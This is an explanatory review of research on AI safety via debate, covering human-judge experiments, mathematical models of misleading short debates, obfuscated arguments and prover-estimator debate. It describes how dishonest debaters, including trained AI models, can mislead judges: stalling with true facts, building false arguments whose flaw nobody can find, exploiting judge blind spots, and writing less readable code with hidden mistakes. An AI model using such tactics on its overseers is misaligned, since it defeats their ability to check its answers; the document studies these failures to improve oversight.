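The 90-second limit does not seem to explain the result. In pilot tests, giving workers anywhere from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the main experiment workers who saw arguments typically answered after 57 seconds. They weren't using all the time they had, which fits OpenAI's experience with workers from the same website and makes the result weak evidence about judges who are trying hard.

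The experiment also showed that a debater trained on such judges might learn to write longer arguments with more quotations. Workers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer for every ten extra words, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation. Length did not favour the false side overall, because arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. But a longer argument won more votes whether its answer was true or false, which is manipulation in the sense used here, although on a small scale.

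The second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges more time and let writers reply to each other's arguments. Parrish's team hired 32 judges from a freelancing website, kept the more accurate half, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges could again look at the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the replies. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, they were wrong 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments. No difference between conditions was statistically significant.

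Some of the writers' tactics resemble those of 2019. One question was about the main concern of an alien spaceship that had captured people. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted real lines about the ship's "masters" and claimed that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. No bounty hunters appear in the story. The reply to the correct argument called it "deceptive".

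Parrish and colleagues found that writers arguing for a wrong answer sometimes lied or took facts out of context, while those arguing for the right answer tended to rely on evidence from the story. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and some of these questions may have had no clearly wrong answer. The OpenAI team had the same difficulty earlier with its physics questions.

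### Debates about a story the judge can't see

Debate did better in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment at New York University. The judges could not see the story, and they were ten percentage points more accurate after debates between people than after consultancies. The more accurate half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their debates, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates.

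These last figures suggest that some people can judge debates as well as OpenAI had hoped, even without recursion or cross-examination. But picking the best judges after seeing their results makes them look better than they are, since some were lucky. Debates about stories with verified quotations are also easier to settle than debates about physics, because a judge can read the quotation herself but can't look up what "displacement" means in a particular sentence.

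When GPT-4 argued, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of their quoted material in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Repetition had also been a sign of trouble in the 2019 debates. Here it probably came from a lack of skill, since the AI was also much worse than people at arguing for wrong answers.

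The results of the two groups of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Parrish's judges already had the story and quotations for both answers, so the arguments could add little. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so a debate can add evidence for the other. Judges in Arnesen's training experiment also did almost as well without rebuttals.

That experiment contains a hint that rebuttal matters more when questions are difficult. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were right on 82.5% of the easier questions after debate and 82.2% after double consultancy. On the harder questions, they were right 65.7% of the time after debate and 62.0% after double consultancy. The 3.7-point gap may be chance, but if debaters were helping judges find mistakes, one would expect the benefit to appear on the harder questions.

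### When critics move on to the next tactic

Irving and colleagues had feared that dishonest debaters might exploit what the judge could not keep in view, and dishonest debaters did so in the physics debates. The tactics in those debates matched those from the cat-or-dog games less closely. Disputes over what a pixel meant resemble disputes over what "the iceberg" meant, but the OpenAI team did not describe invented expert facts among the main problems.

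Critics have to update their predictions when the debate rules change. A critic can still claim that dishonest debaters will mislead judges by shifting the meaning of words, even with cross-examination, and researchers could refute this by running the debates. The critic might instead claim only that dishonest debaters will find some other trick. That may be true, but it can't be tested if the critic takes every failure to find the trick to mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

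The critic can make the claim testable again without naming the trick, by fixing the rules, the questions and the judges' time, and saying how hard people should look for it. Suppose OpenAI's rules stay fixed, skilled debaters can win a prize for defending wrong answers, and judges have ten minutes for each of 100 debates. If judges are right in 97, their true accuracy is very probably above 90%, and the critic was wrong about human debaters of that kind. If they are right in 90, their true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 82%, and the question stays open.

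Supporters' claim that some set of debate rules will work is equally hard to refute if researchers may rewrite the rules after every defeat. Barnes and colleagues partly guarded against this by describing what would count as failure, such as a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably beats the honest side. They did not say how many rule changes they would try before accepting such a result.

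Even a long search by people might miss what a stronger AI debater would find. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance on this point, but hoped for arguments showing that a rule blocks a whole class of tactics. Cross-examination comes close to blocking every trick that relies on giving different answers at different times, if the opponent knows what to ask. It does much less against a debater who divides the problem misleadingly, makes only true claims about the parts, and stays consistent throughout.

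## A mathematical model of misleading short debates

If a debate ends before all the relevant facts come out, a debater can mislead the judge while telling only the truth, even if the judge forgets nothing and has no prejudices. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out mathematically when this happens. They thought some debates would be safe but not all, so they asked for which questions the most persuasive answer is also the accurate one.

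### The parts of the model

The model starts with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. Both debaters know which world is actual, but the judge knows only the probabilities. Someone asks a question, and the debaters choose their answers at the same time. They then take turns arguing, and the judge can run one easy experiment, such as looking up a disputed fact, before deciding which answer is better. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

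Most of the results concern a simpler game called feature debate, which Kovařík and Carey based on the 2018 experiment where debaters revealed pixels. A world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The right answer is also a number from 0 to 1 and depends on some of the features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and ½ means the chances are even. Each argument reveals one new feature, and each debater makes N arguments in a debate of N rounds. Debaters can't lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie, and the judge could then check it and penalize the liar.

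At the end, the judge considers every world that fits the revealed features and takes the average of the right answers in those worlds, weighted by probability. Call this final belief *b*. If Alice answered *a*₁ and Bob answered *a*₂, their payoffs are

Alice: |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and Bob: the same number with the opposite sign.

A debater gains by giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer, whether or not that belief is true. The judge calculates perfectly, and her only error is to treat the revealed features as randomly selected, ignoring the fact that the debaters chose them.

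### Three light switches

Suppose a hall light has three switches, and flipping any one of them turns the light on or off. The light is on when an odd number of switches are up. The judge can't see the hall and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

All three switches are up, so the light is on and the right answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers ½. The debate lasts two rounds, in which Alice reveals that the first two switches are up and Bob describes the wallpaper, which is irrelevant. Whether the light is on still depends on the third switch, so the judge's belief stays at ½. Bob's payoff is ½ and Alice's is −½, so Alice loses despite giving the right answer. Under these rules both debaters do best to answer ½.

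With a third round, Alice could reveal all three switches and Bob couldn't stop her. Kovařík and Carey proved that, in general, a debate of N rounds leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal everything that matters. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world. For some questions, like the one about the light, the error is ½ on average.

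A commenter on LessWrong thought the result was harmless because the judge started and ended at ½, so the debate had neither helped nor misled her. Kovařík replied that he had imagined someone who starts with a belief she wouldn't act on, then becomes convinced that the debate's outcome is correct and acts on it. The commenter seems to be right about the light switches, because a judge who answers ½ is admitting ignorance. On other questions in the paper, however, the judge reaches a definite but false answer.

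### Stalling with true facts

Some questions are unfair to the honest debater. If the answer is yes only when several conditions all hold, an honest debater has to show that each one holds, while a dishonest debater only has to avoid helping. If each condition is very unlikely in advance, a judge who has seen all but one confirmed will still believe the answer is no.

A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey took a question whose true answer was 1 and added an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When Bob, the dishonest debater, reveals the problem, the judge's belief drops to 0, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix.

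For example, suppose Alice has four turns to show that a bridge is safe, and needs three of them to report that it passed three inspections. Bob truthfully says that two of its beams had cracked, but engineers have since replaced both. Alice now needs five turns and has only four, and the judge will doubt that the bridge is safe whichever fact she leaves out. In some versions of the paper's example, Alice needs several turns to answer a single statement from Bob.

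Bob's stalling works because the judge can hear only so many arguments and doesn't ask why Bob chose to mention the cracks. Training a system on these payoffs would reward stalling even if the judge had none of the prejudices or memory lapses that people have.

### The last word

The model also allows debates in which the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose the hall has five switches and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being up, but all five are up. As she learns the switches' positions one by one, her belief that the light is on changes as follows.

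| Switches revealed | Belief that the light is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 98.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100% |

She is confident at every step, and each calculation is correct. In a two-round debate, which has four arguments, whoever speaks last wins.

The LessWrong commenter objected that the judge should be surprised, since by her own estimate the chance of finding all five switches up is one in ten billion. Kovařík agreed, but pointed out that the same thing can happen in an ordinary world if the judge starts with the wrong probabilities, for instance if switches are usually up and she thinks they are usually down. The commenter answered that any alignment method has to assume people are right about something.

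Kovařík and Carey drew a practical test from this. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Researchers can run this test without knowing the right answer. In the four-pixel games of the 2018 digit experiment, the honest side gained 17 percentage points by moving second. Making the liar declare a digit cut that gain to 3 points and also raised the judge's accuracy. But a small change in payoffs doesn't prove that a debate tracks the truth. In the debate about three switches, the order makes no difference, yet the error is still ½.

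### Many weak reasons against two strong ones

Short debates do better when each fact counts for or against an answer independently of the others, as in a list of pros and cons. The log-odds of the facts then add up. Kovařík and Carey proved that each debater should reveal its strongest facts, that the order of speaking doesn't matter, and that the judge's remaining error depends on the facts each side had not yet revealed.

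That remaining error can be large, even when both debaters say only true things. Suppose ten modest facts support the true answer, each worth 0.5 in log-odds, and two striking facts count against it, each worth 1.5. Someone who knew all twelve would have log-odds of 5 − 3 = 2 in favor of the true answer, or a probability of 88%. After two rounds, the judge has heard two modest facts and both striking ones, so her log-odds are 1 − 3 = −2 and she gives the true answer a probability of 12%. After six rounds she is at 50%, and she needs ten to reach 88%.

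The model also gives good results when each later fact matters less. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each argument halves the judge's uncertainty about one feature, her belief is off by at most 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.006 after 55. But Kovařík conceded that such conditions are restrictive, because people arguing about real questions often don't know when further arguments will stop mattering.

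Wei Dai had raised the problem of length in the May 2018 discussion of the debate proposal. Limiting debaters to short statements may be safer, but they then need many rounds to justify a long answer such as a novel or a computer program. Keeping the debates short anyway favors answers with short justifications. A debater might have no room to explain why a program's design is good, and would instead write programs that are small or fast, because those qualities are easier to argue for.

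Irving agreed, though he said one could also call this a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether short debates would give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know". Both happen in the 2019 model. In the example with three switches, the judge ends at ½, which amounts to "I don't know". In the example with two striking facts, the judge ends up fairly sure of something false.

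Wei Dai's other objection is about overconfident claims. Suppose Alice says she is 90% sure of each of ten points, but with more time to think, she would have said 95% for five of them and 85% for the rest. Her confidence is right on average, but Bob can pick one of the points she was too sure of and make her look careless. The 2019 model doesn't cover this case because its debaters know everything about the world and are never overconfident.

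Christiano suggested that developers might not need a new mechanism to prevent this, because they could train a model to predict the outcome of a debate about each smaller question. A judge with these predictions could weigh all ten of Alice's points instead of only the one that Bob attacks.

### Letting debaters challenge a step

The LessWrong commenter mainly objected that feature debate leaves out what makes debate powerful. In the 2018 proposal, a debater can make a large claim and the opponent can challenge any part of it. In feature debate, the judge learns only from the facts the debaters have time to reveal.

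The switch problem is easy to judge if Bob can challenge a single line of Alice's work. Suppose there are 1,000 switches. Alice goes through them in order and, after each one, writes a line recording whether the number of "up" switches so far is odd or even. If her final answer is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong line. The judge checks only that line.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a question takes *s* elementary logical steps to compute, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. These cover the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs. The question about a thousand switches takes about 4,000 such steps, so she reads about 15 bits, while feature debate would need 1,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge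 never misjudges a step. It also requires that someone can break the question into such steps, which may be hard for a question like whether a program is well designed.

Kovařík accepted that the failures in his examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He still expected similar failures with other questions, because under any rules there is probably a limit to how much a debater can explain to a given judge.

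Later work has also strengthened the guarantees of debate protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers on almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a debater's best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. If its assumptions hold, a debater can't gain by lying only on the few questions where lies would otherwise work.

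### Judges who expect selection

A more suspicious judge could have settled the question about three switches. Suppose Bob had answered that the light was off. Alice reveals two switches that are up, and Bob never mentions the third, although he has turns left. If the third switch were down, the light would be off and Bob could win by revealing it, so his silence suggests that it is up. The judge in the 2019 model doesn't draw this conclusion, although many people would.

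Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, studied a judge who plans in advance for debaters to select their evidence. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past rises, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists on opposite sides each submit four examples, which the politician checks. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't learn which side is right by counting the examples.

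Under one proposed method, the politician publicly ranks every possible set of four examples at random before the economists choose, and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets and the other only 70, so the economist with more evidence wins 99.8% of the time. The ranking has nothing to do with wages, and the method works only because the economist with more evidence has more sets to choose from. It would fail if the false side had more arguments available, which is possible when debaters can invent plausible claims that the judge can't check.

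The prospects for debate are worse when no claim can be checked. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models debaters who can say anything without penalty and a judge who knows they only want to win. The judge's best response is to ignore them, so the debate does not improve her accuracy.

### What the theorems can test

The 2019 theorems show that rewarding persuasion can encourage manipulation even when the judge calculates perfectly. Experiments can't refute the theorems, which follow from their assumptions, but they could refute the claim that people judge debates as the modelled judge does. People calculate less accurately than the modelled judge and may be more suspicious, so their errors could be larger or smaller than hers.

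*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly separates the claim that the game rewards correct answers from the hypothesis that a judge who could consider every argument and counterargument would find the truth. Mathematics can support the claim about the game, but the hypothesis needs evidence about people.

There is some evidence from training that debaters learn to exploit judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied debaters trained with a weaker AI judge, reports that debate helped, but says debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Persuading the judge of a true solution also seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. This supports the general worry about incentives, though it doesn't show that debaters stalled or withheld facts as they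 do in the model.

Experiments with people are less helpful, because the model predicts trouble mainly when many facts matter together. Carro and colleagues noted that their questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge, and that they did not involve long chains of reasoning.

Researchers could test this prediction with questions that depend on a known number of facts. They could pay debaters for winning, vary the number of turns, and tell judges how many facts matter but not what they are. If judges did little better than chance until the honest debater had enough turns to reveal every fact, that would match the model's prediction. If judges were often right before then, perhaps because they noticed what a debater avoided mentioning, the model would understate how well people judge short debates.

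## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument so large that neither debater can find the mistake in it, even though both know the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. By then they had changed the rules of debate to stop debaters from dodging questions and shifting the meaning of words, but this problem remained.

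Irving and others had warned years earlier that finding the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation deliberately, and that the resulting argument is hard to tell apart from an honest one.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps. One step is wrong, and the conclusion depends on every step. The judge never misjudges a step she checks, but she has time to check only ten. Since nobody knows where the flaw is, the debaters might as well pick the ten at random. There is a 10% chance that the flawed step is among them, so the false argument survives 90% of the time.

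An honest debater may also need 100 steps, all of them correct, and the ten that the judge checks will always pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, finding ten correct steps should raise her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to 53%.

More time would help, but the dishonest debater can respond by making the argument longer. If it has 1,000 steps, checking ten of them gives only a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

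The problem mostly disappears if an argument needs many mistakes to reach a false conclusion. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough that a few errors can't overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

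### How to build such an argument

The debater starts with an answer that may or may not be true and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the claim, asserts that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way.

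Barnes and Christiano showed with formal logic why this works. Let F be the false answer and A any statement that has a 50% chance of being true. The debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is wrong if A is true, and claim 1 is wrong if A is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

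The debater can then use another uncertain statement to split each claim into two, making four claims, of which exactly one is false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, and still only one is false. In a real debate the uncertain statements also have to seem relevant, which is harder to arrange.

### The factors of a very large number

Barnes and Christiano's own example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it is the product of two primes, but nobody has published what they are. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The debater chooses X so that the two claims are about equally doubtful.

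The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. At least one of the opponent's claims must therefore be wrong, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably choose the part of the range that contains a factor could keep narrowing the range until they reached one, and no known method does that in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere but that finding it would take too long.

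Barnes and Christiano offered this as a simple illustration and didn't think it would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so the opponent's failure to find one is stronger evidence. They were more worried about arguments where the honest debater has no such explanation, or has one but can't make the judge understand it. They noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

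### Why the improved rules don't help

Recursion works only if somebody can choose the claim that contains the mistake. In the dispute about the number of primes up to 20, the honest debater knew which part of the count was wrong. In the argument with 128 claims, the honest debater has to guess at each of seven splits, and will reach the false claim less than 1% of the time.

Cross-examination exposes debaters who change their story, but a dishonest debater using this kind of argument doesn't need to change its story. When questioned, a copy of the debater can define every term and give the same answers every time without revealing the flaw, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

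By December 2020 the rules also let a debater dispute whether a set of claims supports the answer, even if each claim is correct. This helps when a debater divides up a problem in a misleading way. It does not help against an obfuscated argument, because the claims in one would support the answer if they were all true.

Another rule let debaters state probabilities and scored them on accuracy. In principle, a debater who says that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong should do better over many debates than one who is certain of a flawed argument. But this requires judges who can tell a 99% chance from near certainty. For example, the honest debater may be right to be certain of a step, while the opponent gives it a 99% chance of being correct. A judge who can find nothing wrong with the step but is only 97% sure of it will think the opponent's figure is more accurate. Barnes and Christiano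 found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

### Why the judge can't reject every long argument

If the judge rejects every argument she can't fully check, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes a long time to explain. A dishonest debater could then defeat a sound argument just by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere.

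Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics to compare with the dishonest ones. The first had around 30 questions when less than half of it had been expanded. The second, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions, and only one branch had reached a simple, checkable one. They thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined one particular point, because its author hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotations could support that point.

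The judge might instead look for arguments that don't match how an expert would think about the problem. But honest experts often can't present their real reasons either. A physicist may know from long practice that a certain approach works, but have to build a much longer argument for someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano thought experts could justifiably be 90% confident on far more questions than they could argue in steps a layperson could check.

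A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument looked suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reason for suspicion might be something like a feeling that one way of approaching physics problems tends to get messy, which is hard to prove to a judge.

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. The earlier NEXP result assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust debate only on problems in MA. These are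 problems with a written proof that a checker with limited time can verify with high confidence, using coin flips. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to read, provided they are short enough for the debaters to search.

### A careful judge can still be misled

The judge in the 100-step example has no prejudice, isn't swayed by frightening stories, and remembers everything. Teaching her to reason better wouldn't help, because her reasoning is already correct. Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This kept out careless judges, but it couldn't help either debater find the flaw.

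A judge who knew enough physics to find the mistake herself would solve the problem, but she wouldn't need a debate.

This method counts as manipulation because it works nearly as well for a false answer as for a true one, even though it exploits no weakness in the judge's mind. In the 100-step example, it succeeds 90% of the time for a false answer and 100% of the time for a true one. A debater can even use it without knowing whether its answer is true. The method manipulates the verdict without changing the judge's feelings or other beliefs, and a debater trained only on verdicts could learn it without any plan to deceive.

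### What the physics debates showed

The evidence from 2020 consists of examples. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each, they saw no easier way to find the flaw than to check every step.

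They also gave examples from debates with no formal structure, but were less sure how much the tactic helped there. A dishonest debater in a free discussion can already be vague, change the subject or pretend to misunderstand, so it has less need for a carefully built argument.

A commenter asked whether other experts had been shown the arguments to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes said this had not been done systematically and that she would be excited for someone to try it. She added that people might not be naturally good at making such arguments even if AI systems were.

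She was even more cautious when she spoke to Filan in April 2021, calling "experiments" a slightly strong word for the work. The team had come up with some obfuscated arguments and "eyeballed them", and it seemed to her that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She said she might notice if an argument about mechanics took an oddly complicated route, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looked like.

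She didn't think the team had established the problem in a way that should convince others, but she remained pessimistic. She thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that no further change to the rules would fix it.

Barnes hoped at the time that a different method, called imitative generalization, would work for knowledge that a system has picked up from data and can't easily defend step by step. Suppose a system has learned to recognise breeds of dog from labelled photographs. Researchers would search for a written guide that lets people label those photographs correctly, and ask people whether its rules are plausible. People would accept a rule that huskies look like wolves, but reject a rule that any picture with snow in it shows a husky. They could then use the guide to label new photographs. Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed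 likely to work for large systems.

### A debate in which Bob only gives odds

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in June 2025. In it, the two debaters have different jobs, so the one attacking an argument no longer has to find the flaw.

Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and she breaks it down again. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

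In each round before the last, Alice's reward depends on how Bob's estimate for the current claim compares with what his estimates for its parts imply. She gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, her reward depends on how Bob's estimate compares with the person's judgement. Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's, and later rounds count for more.

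Suppose Alice presents a false argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be correct. These estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains one percentage point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 99 points in the remaining case. On average she gains nothing, so Bob defeats the argument without finding its flaw.

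*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compared Bob's position to that of someone reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer may be able to say where. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to judge correctly how suspicious to be.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof first shows that if Alice is honest, can answer every smaller claim correctly, and has an argument of the right kind, she can earn a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does. It then shows that if she often lies, Bob can keep her average reward below that minimum using only moderately more computation than she does. So if Alice plays as well as she can, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, she will answer almost all questions correctly.

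The guarantee applies to questions on average, so the wrong side may still win a particular debate. It also requires Alice and Bob to have similar knowledge, and it fails if Alice is stronger than Bob. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context.

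The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, and getting them would take an exponential amount of computation, so nobody can run it. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training would find an equally good strategy.

### The stability assumption

The "argument of the right kind" has to be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't make a large difference to its conclusion. Suppose Alice has an honest argument of 100 correct steps, and Bob responds exactly as he did to the false one. He says that one step must be wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being correct. Alice can correctly say that his estimate for any step is too low, but this corrects it by only one percentage point. Bob's small errors about the steps leave him completely wrong about the conclusion.

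The researchers measure stability with a number, ρ. If Bob's estimate for each part is wrong by at most ε, his estimate for the conclusion can be wrong by at most ρ × ε. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100.

Their example of a stable argument is about whether most studies support a drug. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, Bob has to reject 50 of the favourable ones to deny that they are a majority. Even if he spreads his doubts evenly, he has to doubt each favourable study by 25%, so Alice gains 25 percentage points when she picks a sound one. Here ρ is only 4.

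| Argument | Parts that must fail | ρ | Honest Alice's guaranteed reward after one round of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all needed | 1 of 100 | 100 | 1/10,000 |
| 200 of 300 studies favourable | 50 of 200 | 4 | 1/16 |

In general, the guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting and the largest reward in the final round is 1. A very small reward is easy to lose in the noise of training.

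The proof allows Bob an amount of computation that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes in one round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if she makes a few claims per round. She could instead split a chain of 128 steps in half seven times, but her guaranteed reward would then be 1/256, about as weak a signal as searching the steps at random would give.

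Stability is difficult to define correctly. The original definition in *Avoiding Obfuscation* led to an error in the main theorem. Three new authors, added in the July 2026 version, found and fixed it.

If no stable argument exists, Alice still can't gain by lying, but she may be unable to win honestly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the system returns no answer to such questions. The researchers suggested using computer-checked proofs for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate for subjects where many pieces of evidence point the same way. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

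### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many people's minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She argued that a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones.

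This objection is fair. The new rules stop rewarding the false 100-step argument, but they do little to help the true one win. They are still better than ignoring long arguments, because a long argument with plenty of independent evidence can win.

Barnes also gave some reasons for optimism. She thought her recipe plausibly doesn't work for every false claim, since debaters may know more about how the parts of a subject fit together than the recipe assumes. The honest debaters in her physics experiments may also have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. And someone might find rules for detecting whether debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Such rules would distinguish the proof about RSA-2048 from the false claim about its factors.

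### Experiments with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final claims in place of a person. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the gap between its probabilities and those verdicts, and the prover by reinforcement learning.

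Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to one half.

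Guan and Hou blamed a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because their models couldn't break a claim into sensible parts and so didn't fairly test the rules. Guan and Hou acknowledged that the models were small and the debates shallow, and that they hadn't measured obfuscation. The experiment does show that a proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

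Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write less readable programs with mistakes that evaluators missed. The comparison with debate is only partial, because no equally capable opponent looked for those mistakes. The result doesn't show that a debater couldn't have found them.

Irving wrote in the same comments that experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who spend a long time on each question, and to require them to be right almost every time. Studies that look only for a significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, which pushes researchers towards short and easy ones.

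### How to test the claim

The 2020 claim has three parts, each of which experiments could refute: a debater can build an argument for a false answer, an equally capable opponent can't find the flaw in it, and the judge can't tell it from an honest argument.

For example, physicists could write 60 arguments of about 30 steps each. Half would be for wrong answers and contain a single flawed step. Other physicists of similar ability, who know the right answers, would try to identify the flawed steps. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. If they found most of the flaws, that would count strongly against the claim, at least for people and questions of that kind. If they did little better than guessing, judges could then decide whether each argument was sound after hearing both sides discuss it. The problem would be confirmed only if the judges also did little better than chance. Researchers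 could repeat the test with models trained to win debates, which may be much better than people at building such arguments and at finding their flaws.

New rules could refute the stronger claim that no change to debate will help. They would have to reward honest arguments that depend on every step without also rewarding false arguments that look the same.

None of this would show how often the problem arises in questions people want answered. Jacob Pfau, of the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested studying this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau chose the task because it resembles giving research advice, where good judgement matters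 and nobody can point to a single wrong step. He said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a task. If honest debaters could rarely find any, many true answers would go unrewarded under the prover-estimator rules.

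## Superhuman manipulation of the judge through text

An obfuscated argument can defeat a judge who reasons soundly. The most extreme warning about debate is that the judge's reasoning might not matter at all, because a capable enough debater would find words that make her rule in its favour, or do something worse, before the opponent can respond. Irving and colleagues called this a mind hack but gave no example.

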